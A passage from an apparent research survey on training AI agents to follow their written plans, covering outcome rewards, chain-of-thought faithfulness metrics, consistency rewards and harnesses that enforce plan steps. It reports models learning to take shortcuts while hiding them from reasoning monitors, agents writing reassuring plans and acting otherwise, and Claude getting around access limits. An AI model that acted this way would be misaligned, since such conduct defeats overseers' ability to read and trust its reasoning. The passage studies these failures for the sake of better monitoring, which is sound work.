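A real run may contain dozens of actions, and the simplest methods, such as one described in *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), give them all the same advantage, based on the whole run. If the agent in the hypothetical database migration skipped the restore check and finished successfully, it would get a positive advantage for skipping the check, as it would for everything else it did.

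If the check made no difference to success, these pushes would cancel out over many runs, but checks use up actions. Suppose the restore check rescues one training run in 10,000, because a failed migration and a bad backup rarely coincide, while the extra actions make the agent hit its step limit in one run in 50. An outcome reward would then favour skipping the check, even if the user would have been happy to wait. This kind of reward is least accurate for steps that guard against rare disasters.

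Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, call a related problem "credit drift". A reward at the end of a run is the same whether the agent reasoned soundly or succeeded by chance, so training may reinforce actions that rested on false beliefs. For example, an agent that opens a cupboard for the wrong reason and happens to find the mug gets full credit for its reasoning.

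Training also stops correcting mismatches on tasks the agent always solves. If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. For that reason, Hou and colleagues dropped questions that their starting model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This method will mostly leave an agent's habits on easy tasks unchanged, whether they are good or bad.

### When the reward favours following the plan

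The example assumed that the agent could learn that X works better without consulting its plan. Suppose instead that the best approach differs from task to task and the model can work it out only by writing. Its plan names the right approach 90% of the time, so following the plan succeeds 90% of the time and doing the opposite succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that follows 70% of its plans then succeeds in

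$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66$$

of its attempts. If it followed every plan, it would succeed in 90%. The reward now favours fidelity, although nobody compares the plan with the action.

The two arguments therefore differ on whether the model could choose as well without the text. In the file-moving experiment described earlier, small models broke the rule far more often when they acted without reasoning first. An outcome reward should make such models rely more on their reasoning, but it need not have that effect on a model that would choose equally well without reasoning.

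*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes the hopeful view that this kind of training spontaneously aligns a model's reasoning with its behaviour. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect or predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning.

Even a model that needs written reasoning may leave something important out of it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives an example from medical diagnosis in which the model couldn't reach its answer without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answer, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. An agent could likewise follow every step of its plan but decide the details for reasons the plan doesn't mention.

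### Reasoning before and after training

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how outcome-based training affects written reasoning. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus, and took two measurements before and after training.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model's answer depends on its text. The researchers cut the reasoning after each token and forced the model to answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after reading the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$. Then

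$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions that these probabilities define. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.25 for the first half of the text and 1 for the rest. With natural logarithms, CIR is about 0.19. If the probability starts at 0.95 instead, CIR is only about 0.01, because the text barely changed the probability of the answer.

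The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether someone else could get the answer from the text. GPT-4o mini read the reasoning, with any explicit statement of the answer deleted, and tried to solve the puzzle twice, once with the question and once without it. A text scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a text can pass without containing every necessary step.

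In the main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. That figure fits 17 of 27 tasks, which would mean that SR fell only on tasks with gains below 50 points.

This gives some support to both arguments. Where training made a very large difference, the model seems to have learned to solve the puzzle in its written reasoning. In geometry, for example, it began to write out slopes, line equations and an intersection. On matrix manipulation, however, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a high-level plan or a partial restatement of the task. That text looked like a plan, but the answer hardly depended on it.

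Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both scores below 0.15, direct answering did better by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning model did better by 18 points. The reasoning text therefore became or stayed useless mainly on tasks where the model didn't need it, as the counterargument implies. The comparison is slightly circular, because Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by their scores at the end of training. But the scores at the start also predicted the final scores, with a correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

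CIR can fall even when a model still uses its text. A model that learns to reach its conclusion early and then checks it for the rest of the text would score lower, even if it still needed the early part. In the first example above, reaching the conclusion a quarter of the way through gives a CIR just under 0.1. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and some of those models may have been using the opening of their text. Cutting reasoning short can also disturb a model in other ways, as the intervention experiments showed.

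The strongest evidence that the reward alone doesn't determine how training turns out comes from changing the model's starting point. On eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, the researchers first trained the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, without showing it the final answers. They then applied the ordinary outcome reward.

| Worked examples before training | Final CIR | Final SR |
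|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18 to 0.28 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from around 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model had apparently lacked a useful way of reasoning about these puzzles. Once it had one, the same reward that had let the text wither helped to strengthen it. (Adding a direct reward for either measure also raised both.)

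These experiments only partly resemble an agent following a plan. The models were small, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each puzzle needed only a single answer, so no new observation could make the plan obsolete partway through, and the model never had to remember the plan forty actions later. CIR also measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the two agree, so it would be high even for an agent that always did the opposite of its plan.

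### Mismatches in agents that look at images

The agent in *FrameThinker* answers questions about a video over several turns, writing a thought and then acting in each. It can request a stretch of frames, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer the question. The training reward depended mainly on whether the answer was correct. While designing the reward, He and colleagues found that the agent could state one thing, do another, and still answer correctly by chance, and that the reward would reinforce this mismatch.

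In one run, the agent wrote that the scene it needed was near frame 4974, then requested frames 1400 to 1500. In another, it looked up the time 0:34, learned that this was frame 815, wrote that the event was probably near there, and requested frames 565 to 645. In both runs, the agent's next action clearly didn't match its stated intention. These examples don't show how often such mismatches occur, and the agent may have made the same kind of mistake before reinforcement learning began.

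Correct runs also earned a bonus for including certain actions, so the reward didn't depend only on outcomes. In the smaller experiments, looking up a frame number added 0.2. Suppose one attempt answers correctly after a pointless lookup, another answers correctly without one, and two fail. The rewards are 1.2, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99. Without a further check, the attempt with the pointless lookup gets stronger reinforcement than the correct one without it. He and colleagues added a check that withholds the reward from inconsistent runs.

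One of their failed experiments shows that a high consistency score can be misleading. When they rewarded the agent for taking more turns, training eventually collapsed, and the thought section became a copy of the action. Comparing each stated intention with the next action would have found perfect agreement, because the agent was writing the command twice instead of reasoning.

Hou and colleagues studied two agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that crop an image to find a small object. Other teams had trained both with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged that in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's, at least one crop contained an object the question asked about. For the other correct answers, the agents never cropped the right place, and perhaps guessed from the answer options or the full image.

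Hou and colleagues suspect that the rewards caused this, because training rewarded correct answers or any use of a tool, but not using the tool well. That is plausible, but the percentages describe finished models, so they don't show what training changed. They also measure whether a crop was useful, not whether it matched a plan. An agent that says it will crop the left-hand sign and then does so has followed its plan, even if the answer was on the right-hand sign.

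A third agent, Thyme, is more relevant to whether agents do what they plan. It called image tools in fewer than 10% of the runs, but it often reasoned as though it had a cropped image that it had never made. Its developers seem to have included a reward for consistency, so rewarding only results can't fully explain this mismatch.

The best evidence about training in *CodeV* comes from Hou and colleagues' own model, which they first taught to use image tools from examples and then trained with a reward for accuracy only. Its average score rose from 61.7 to 67.5 on perception tests and from 47.7 to 51.2 on reasoning tests, but it gradually stopped using the tools and reasoned in text alone. When they skipped the examples, the model quickly stopped using the tools because its attempts with code succeeded less often at that stage than its direct answers.

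Dropping a tool that doesn't help is sensible, and it contradicts the agent's plan only if the agent keeps saying it will crop. But it shows how an outcome reward can remove a behaviour that developers deliberately taught. If a company trains an agent to test every backup and then rewards it only for finished migrations, the agent may stop testing backups.

### Knowing and doing after training

The main evidence against this comes from bandit experiments by Schmied and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train models that wrote their reasoning before pressing a button, and they report in their abstract that this narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, they measured that gap directly only in a 27-billion-parameter model that had not received this training. For the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models they trained, they report how well the models played, not how often an action followed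 from a correct calculation.

Training reduced how much reward the models lost compared with always pressing the best button. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 12% more of them after training, although the share it tried fell during the first third of training before recovering. The model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave little reward. Training cut the share of such presses from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repetitions, but the tendency remained strong when there were many.

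We would expect these results if the models had become better at acting on what they knew, but also if they had learned to explore more without relying more on their calculations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeating the original measurement on a trained model.

Another result from Schmied and colleagues supports the idea that outcome rewards can work through the text. When they trained the smaller model without written reasoning, it barely reached the level of the untrained model with reasoning. When the smaller model could write its reasoning, raising its limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought it up to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's learning from rewards seems to have depended heavily on writing.

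But the task didn't require written reasoning. The researchers also trained the model to copy an expert program, once with the program's calculations written out and once with only its actions. Both versions played about as well as the expert. So a model may need written reasoning at one stage of training but not at another, and the reward's effect on fidelity could change as training continues.

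A bandit is also an unusually easy setting for this sort of training, because the agent gets a reward after every press, so it is fairly clear which decision earned it. An agent that gets a single reward after a hundred actions has much less information about which of them earned it.

### Neglect and pressure

So far the reward has ignored the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes written reasoning as a representation that a model learns because it helps produce the output, and whose contents depend on the pressures that shape it. If nothing rewards accuracy, the text may become less accurate, but nothing rewards it for being misleading either. This neglect differs from pressure, where the reward depends on what the text contains and the model can get more reward by changing what it writes.

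Suppose a task has a shortcut that the developers don't want the agent to use. The grader gives 1 point for success and subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut, but it can't detect whether the agent used it.

| Attempt | Advantage if the grader ignores the text | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the shortcut, takes it, succeeds | +1 | +0.30 |
| Takes the shortcut silently, succeeds | +1 | +1.51 |
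| Takes no shortcut, fails | −1 | −0.90 |
| Takes no shortcut, fails | −1 | −0.90 |

When training rewards only results, it reinforces a shortcut equally whether or not the agent's plan mentions it. If training also penalizes plans that mention the shortcut, it reinforces taking the shortcut without mentioning it five times as much as taking it openly. The agent is still rewarded for taking the shortcut.

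Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes something similar in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

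The 61% measures a fall in vocabulary, not in the number of shortcuts the model admitted to. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 open and 11 silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent ones would have quadrupled. The model probably also discussed the shortcuts it mentioned more briefly or in different words.

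Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden, presumably from the system that scored the model. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This is useful evidence that pressure on the text caused the change in how often the model mentioned shortcuts, and that leaving the reasoning unscored would not have caused it alone, at least over a run of this length. However, this is only one pair of runs, and the model might have become less open in ways that a word count would miss.

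The same thing could happen to plans. If developers reward an agent for plans that reviewers approve, and separately for finished tasks, the agent can earn both rewards by writing a reassuring plan and then doing whatever works. A penalty for risky steps would have the same effect if it applied only to the plan. An agent that empties the activity log but has learned to leave that step out of its plans is harder to supervise than one that still writes it down.

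Developers can also put pressure on the text without meaning to judge its content. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists compression among the things that degrade monitorability, alongside direct pressure from a monitor and habits that spread from other training. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is typically more monitorable, and Yu and colleagues found that CIR and SR tended to rise where reasoning got longer. The video agent trained by He and colleagues had no reward for length, and it wrote less and less as training went on. A company that charges for tokens or limits them might push its agents to write even less.

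### Pretraining as a rival explanation

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. A newer agent usually differs from an older one in both stages. If the newer agent follows its plans less closely, the cause could be the rewards or a more capable pretrained model.

The second explanation is plausible, because a more capable model may decide more before it writes anything. Its plan may then describe a decision it has already made, or one it later replaces, regardless of what the developers rewarded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* warns more generally that changes in training procedure, data and scale could threaten monitorability.

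The two explanations can also combine. The derivation above showed that an outcome reward favours fidelity when the model needs its text to choose well. Models with better pretraining may need their text less often, so the same reward on the same tasks could train a weak model to follow its plans but not a strong one. Most of the experiments here used small models, so outcome rewards may help fidelity less in the best current agents than these results suggest. But the strongest agents also take on harder tasks, where they may still need to write to choose well.

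### Measuring plans before and after

Yu and colleagues measured answers to puzzles, Hou and colleagues measured crops, Schmied and colleagues measured button presses, and Google measured vocabulary. A direct test would be to record one agent's plans and traces on a fixed set of tasks, train the agent with a reward for results alone, and record them again. Both versions would share the same pretraining, so pretraining couldn't explain a difference between them.

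The researchers would have to check whether training changes the plans themselves. Training might teach an agent to write shorter or vaguer plans, which are easier to complete, so a drop in plan length could look like a large gain in fidelity. It would help to compare plans of equal length, and to give the trained agent the untrained agent's plans to see whether it still follows them.

The test should also include some tasks where the agent can easily tell the right action from the request, without a plan. Others should require it to work something out in the plan, such as an order of steps that satisfies several constraints, so that it fails if it ignores the result. If the derivation is right, training should raise fidelity on the second kind of task and have no consistent effect on the first. If fidelity falls on both, outcome rewards reduce it more than the derivation predicts.

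## Ways to make agents follow their plans

Developers can train an agent with a reward for following its written plan, or they can run it inside a program that gives it the steps and blocks other actions. Rewards have made agents more consistent in some experiments, but an agent can also earn them by writing plans that are easy to match. A program can guarantee the order in which an agent receives its steps, but not that the agent carries out each one properly.

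### Adding a reward for a match

In the earlier example of four attempts at one task, rewarding only success reinforced planning X and doing Y as much as planning X and doing X. If the developers add 0.5 to the reward whenever the action matches the plan, the rewards become 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of about 0.415. This table compares the resulting advantages with those for two other designs.

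| Plan, action, result | Success only | 0.5 for any match | 0.5 for a match that succeeds | No reward for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, X, succeeds | +1 | +1.51 | +1.35 | +1.73 |
| X, Y, succeeds | +1 | +0.30 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| X, X, fails | −1 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| Y, Y, fails | −1 | −0.90 | −0.96 | −0.58 |

If any action that matches the plan earns a bonus, doing X after plan X gets +1.51 and −0.90, a net of about +0.6. Doing Y after plan X gets only +0.30, so the update now favours following the plan. If only successful matches earn the bonus, the net for X falls to about +0.4 while Y gets +0.58, so the update still favours the mismatch. Withholding all reward from mismatches has the largest effect.

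A bonus for following the plan also provides a training signal on tasks easy enough that every attempt succeeds, where a reward for success alone leaves every advantage at zero. If one of four successful attempts departs from its plan, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58.

The bonus can also make an agent stick to a bad plan. Suppose, as before, that X succeeds 80% of the time and Y 40%. After writing plan Y, the agent expects a reward of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for following it and 0.8 for switching to X. It will learn to plan X from the start if it can tell in advance that X is better. If it finds out only after writing the plan, it gets more reward by ignoring what it has learned, unless the matching rule accepts announced revisions.

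### A consistency reward for phone agents

In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to operate a phone. They trained it on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, with 85% of the reward for choosing the correct action and 15% for consistency between the agent's thought and its action. A set of rules checks consistency by detecting words that reveal an intention. For example, a step counts as a contradiction if the agent's thought is to type but it taps instead.

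The untrained model contradicted itself in 59.3% of steps. The worked examples made the largest difference, cutting this to 27.6%. Reinforcement learning without the consistency reward barely changed the rate (26.7%), while adding the reward lowered it to 16.3%.

Hu and colleagues used the same rules to train the agent and to measure its consistency, so part of the improvement may be specific to those rules. The rules compare the type of action, any text to be typed and the direction of a swipe. They may not detect when an agent's stated plan is to tap one button but it taps another, which is a common failure in phone agents.

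The effect on success was small. Some of the test screens were altered so that the original next step no longer made sense and the agent should back out. With the consistency reward, success rose from 76.8% to 78.3% on these screens and fell from 66.1% to 64.4% on ordinary ones. The test had about 680 altered and 950 ordinary steps, so both differences could be due to chance.

When Hu and colleagues rewarded consistency alone, success fell to 5.7% on ordinary screens but stayed at 77.4% on altered ones. The right response to an altered screen was to press a system button such as Back or Home. The agent had presumably learned to say it would press such a button and then press it, almost regardless of the task.

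### Rewarding adherence to a longer plan

A phone agent's thought usually covers one action. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, rewarded adherence to a plan for the whole task. Their planner and executor run on the same small model, and the planner can rewrite the remaining steps after each action. Training has three stages:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plans. A judge gives each action 2 points if it fully complies with the current step, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it does not. The agent also earns reward for correct formatting and for completing the task efficiently.
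2. The agent learns to write its own plans, and the judge scores them for correctness, ease of execution and format.
3. The reward depends only on format and efficient completion.

Supplying the plans in the first stage is sensible because the agent can't raise its adherence score by writing an easier plan. The second stage lacks this protection. The score for ease of execution depends partly on whether the executor's actions match the plan, so the planner can raise this score by describing what the executor would have done anyway. The last stage removes the adherence reward, so the agent could gradually stop following its plans on tasks where it doesn't need them.

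Lu and colleagues trained three models that averaged 68.5 to 70.4 across six benchmarks, compared with 63.3 to 67.0 for the same models after ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores measure task completion and efficiency, not how closely the agents followed their plans. The comparison agents worked without an overall plan, so the gain could come from planning itself or from training in stages. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the first plans, judged compliance, simulated the environment and graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

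### Training agents to act on their written beliefs

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must decide when they have enough evidence to answer. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". This line states a belief rather than a plan, but it clearly implies that the agent should keep looking.

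Depending on the model and benchmark, untrained models committed to one answer in 3% to 68% of turns where the evidence was insufficient and the agent had written a line listing several answers. After training, they did so in 0.1% to 2.2% of those turns.

The reward for this training never compares the action with the line. The simulator knows the rules of each game, so it can calculate the exact probability of every possible answer from the evidence the agent has seen. A teacher program uses those probabilities $b$ to decide how likely it would be to take each action $u$, and the agent's reward is

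$$R=\log \pi^*(u\mid b)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy. With two cups left, lifting one of them gets a reward of about 0. Naming a cup gets −7.42, because the teacher would do so only about 0.06% of the time. The penalty is the same whether or not the guess turns out to be right, so luck earns nothing.

The trained agents took more steps, and an agent that had only learned to wait longer would also commit less often. But on new versions of the training games, the trained agents still gave 35% to 43% of their answers too early. In runs of about eight steps, a rate of 2.2% per turn could explain fewer than half of these early answers. Many of the others probably came after the agent had wrongly narrowed its line to one possibility, which suggests that the agents were acting on what they wrote.

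Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. An ordinary reward for correct answers lowered it by 1.0 point. Two of the benchmarks were new to the agents, including one in which a robot searches and tests objects in simulated kitchens.

In a separate test on one model, Sin and colleagues rewarded only the accuracy of the written line. Success on the training games stayed at about 25%, and success on the kitchen tasks fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. Rewarding good actions, by contrast, made the agent act on its text. The method needs a simulator that can compute exactly what the evidence implies, which is practical for cups and puzzles but much harder for software repair or a database migration.

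### A faithfulness reward that failed

Mendi and Bent tried to reward faithfulness itself in their assistant that decides whether to speak in a group conversation. Their reward was

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1+0.3\,d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a decision which changes without the full reasoning must have depended on it.

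The reward didn't work. On a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model scored 0.549, compared with 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.536 before training. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs that used the same reward with different random seeds. The model also didn't come to depend more on its reasoning, even though the bonus rewarded this.

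The likely reason, according to Mendi and Bent, is that the bonus rewarded the model for depending on the presence of a reasoning block rather than on its content. The model speaks almost every time if it has no proper reasoning, and silence was correct in about 87% of cases. A model that correctly stayed silent could therefore often earn the bonus whatever it had written. A better reward would compare the shortened reasoning with filler of the same length, so that the format alone earns no bonus.

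Training also gave the model nothing to learn from in the hardest cases, because its eight attempts at a decision all earned the same reward when all of them were wrong.

The model's stated reason for speaking did match the true reason more often after this training, in 47.4% of cases compared with 37.8% before it and 42.5% after training for accuracy alone. A reader might well have found the new explanations more convincing, but the model's decisions did not depend on them any more than before.

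### Vague plans and easy matches

A reward for matching plans to actions can change either the actions or the plans. An agent that often departs from its plan can earn the reward by following the plan more closely, or by writing a vague one, such as "find a suitable approach and apply it", which nearly any action would match. In the example of four attempts, a success after this vague plan would earn the same 1.5 as a success after a specific plan that the agent followed. The vague plan is also safer for the agent, because its actions are less likely to depart from it.

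Hu and colleagues reduce this incentive by scoring a vague thought 0.5, compared with 1 for a match and 0 for a contradiction. An agent that follows its specific intentions with probability $m$ scores $m$ on average when it is specific, so specific thoughts score higher than vague ones only when $m$ is above 0.5. The untrained model contradicted itself more than half the time, so training it directly with this reward might have taught it to be vague. Hu and colleagues therefore trained it on examples first, which raised its consistency to 71%. Vague thoughts remained rare, at 1.0% of steps after plain reinforcement learning with the consistency reward.

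The neutral score may not work as well for longer plans. A plan can name real actions, such as "export the database" and "run tests", without specifying which tables or which tests. An agent could follow that plan exactly and still skip the ones the user cared about. Developers would have to score the plan's detail separately, preferably before the agent acts, so that the score can't depend on how easily the actions match the plan.

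Agents can also earn a consistency reward by writing the plan only after they have settled on an action. In a related problem with a different reward, the thoughts of a video agent built by He and colleagues turned into copies of its commands. A consistency reward can also fail to produce consistency, as seems to have happened with the image agent Thyme.

### Handing out the steps one at a time

A program can keep track of the plan and send the executor one step at a time, along with any earlier results that the step needs. It also records where the agent stopped.

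Oota and colleagues compared this with leaving the plan in the context of an ordinary loop. In one condition, the model chose one of the four planning modes described earlier, and ordinary code sent the task to the matching executor. They also ran every executor on every task. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Model | Plan in context | Executor chosen by the model | Best single executor |
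|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen | 3.6% | 3.4% | 5.2% (search) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.7% (predefined) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
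| SWE-bench | Qwen | 22.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench | Gemma | 12.6% | 25.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena | Qwen | 33.8% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena | Gemma | 30.4% | 43.2% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

In the headline result, DeepSeek's success rate on the household tasks rose from 48.0% to 91.8% with the executor that turned out best, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. When the model chose the executor itself, the success rate was 72.1%, still a large improvement.

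The models weren't good at choosing executors for tasks. When Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, success didn't reliably fall in any of the ten combinations they tested. So a model's declaration that a task calls for a certain kind of plan is very weak evidence of what that task needs. Showing the model examples of tasks with the executors that suited them usually helped, and in the best case raised success from 65.6% to 81.2%.

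### Why the executors did better

Better adherence to the plan doesn't explain most of the gain. The executors send out steps in order by design, so Oota and colleagues didn't score their traces with the strict rule, but they did count how many planned steps each one finished. These are DeepSeek's results on the household tasks:

| Executor | Runs that finished every planned step | Tasks completed |
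|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Sequential | 100% | 63.3% |
| Hierarchical | 37.1% | 84.0% |

The sequential executor finished every step of its revised plans but completed only 63.3% of tasks. The hierarchical executor finished the fewest plans but did much better. It usually made more calls to the model and produced more text. Its better results may be due to this extra work or to giving each worker a smaller problem.

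The search executor did best, but it also made several attempts at each task, 3.3 on average for DeepSeek on the household tasks. To measure how much the extra attempts helped, Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary loop three times without a plan and let the search executor's judge pick one attempt. DeepSeek's success rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, far short of the search executor's 91.8%. Even a judge that always recognised a successful attempt would have reached only 60.0%, so the attempts with plans must have been better. One reason could be that the plans sent the agent to different places, such as the fridge in one attempt and the countertop in another.

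Search had no such advantage in software repair, where it fixed 40.0% of bugs with DeepSeek and 29.6% with Qwen, compared with 41.0% and 30.4% for three ordinary attempts and a judge. Search also requires an environment that the program can reset. An agent can't migrate a live database three times and keep the best result, although it could search on copies.

The predefined executor shows the effect of enforcement alone more clearly, because it follows one fixed list and makes one attempt. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, it did better than a plan placed in the context. It did equally well in one and worse in two. DeepSeek's success rate rose by 7.6 percentage points on household tasks but fell by 10.0 on WebArena. Gemma, the weakest model, gained the most, including 36.2 points on household tasks. The plans also differed between the two arrangements, so enforcement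 may not account for all of these changes.

An agent may not finish the steps of a plan even when a program hands them out. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's predefined executor completed the whole plan in 1% of runs but fixed 37.2% of the bugs. Many of the plans were probably impossible to complete because the agent wasn't allowed to run tests. Someone who needs every step done would want the program to report unfinished steps, even when the patch works.

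### Blocking actions that don't match

A program can also check each action before it takes effect. He and colleagues check their trained video agent with the same rules they use to withhold rewards during training. The rules flag redundant actions and breaks in logic as well as actions that contradict the agent's thought. If the agent fails the check, the program ends the attempt, and the agent can retry or fall back on another method.

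He and colleagues report that the check also improved accuracy. Stopping an agent partway through a question about a video wastes only time. A half-finished migration could leave the database unusable, so there the program should reject only the single action and let the agent propose another.

False alarms add up over a long task. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of valid actions, and its errors are independent, a run of 30 actions has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that blocked everything outside the plan would be much worse, because 87% of actions in the real coding sessions described earlier matched no planned step, and most of them were probably routine. It makes more sense to let agents read files freely and to check actions that change or delete something.

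The invented database migration shows how different controls would work:

| Control | Effect on the migration | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand out steps in order | The agent receives the restore check and rehearsal before the live migration | A backup that leaves out the activity log | The agent can't switch to a better order |
| Block changes outside the current step | The agent can't empty the log to free space | The same partial backup, because exporting tables is allowed | Work stops when the disk fills up |
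| Test each result before moving on | The program finds that the log is missing from the backup | Faults that nobody wrote a test for | Someone has to write the tests in advance |
| Require approval for revisions | The user decides whether a partial test run is enough | Changes that the agent doesn't present as revisions | Work waits for an answer |

Blocks also have to apply to the tools themselves. An agent that is only told not to delete data may ignore the instruction or find a way around it, as Claude did with access limits in Anthropic's internal use and evaluations.

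### Approving revisions

A program that blocks unplanned actions achieves little if the agent can freely rewrite the plan. The agent could add "empty the activity log" as a step, and the program would then allow it. So the program also has to control changes to the approved plan.

The simplest rule is to forbid revisions, but this sometimes made agents perform worse in experiments by Oota and colleagues. The sequential executor, which could revise its plan, did better than the predefined one in seven of the twelve combinations and worse in five. Being able to revise seems to have helped all three models on household tasks, by 3.5 to 11.2 percentage points, probably because an agent has to look around before it knows where anything is. In software repair, two of the three models did better with a fixed plan, by 6.4 and 7.7 points.

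Asking the user to approve every revision would still let the agent change its plan, but it could mean a question after almost every step. A program could instead compare the old and new plans and ask only when the agent removes a check or adds a step that changes live data. It would automatically accept other revisions, such as replacing one file search with another. For this to work, the agent or the developer would have to label the checks and the steps that change data when the agent writes the plan. If the agent does the labelling, the user should review the labels along with the plan, since a wrong label could let a dangerous revision through without the user's approval.
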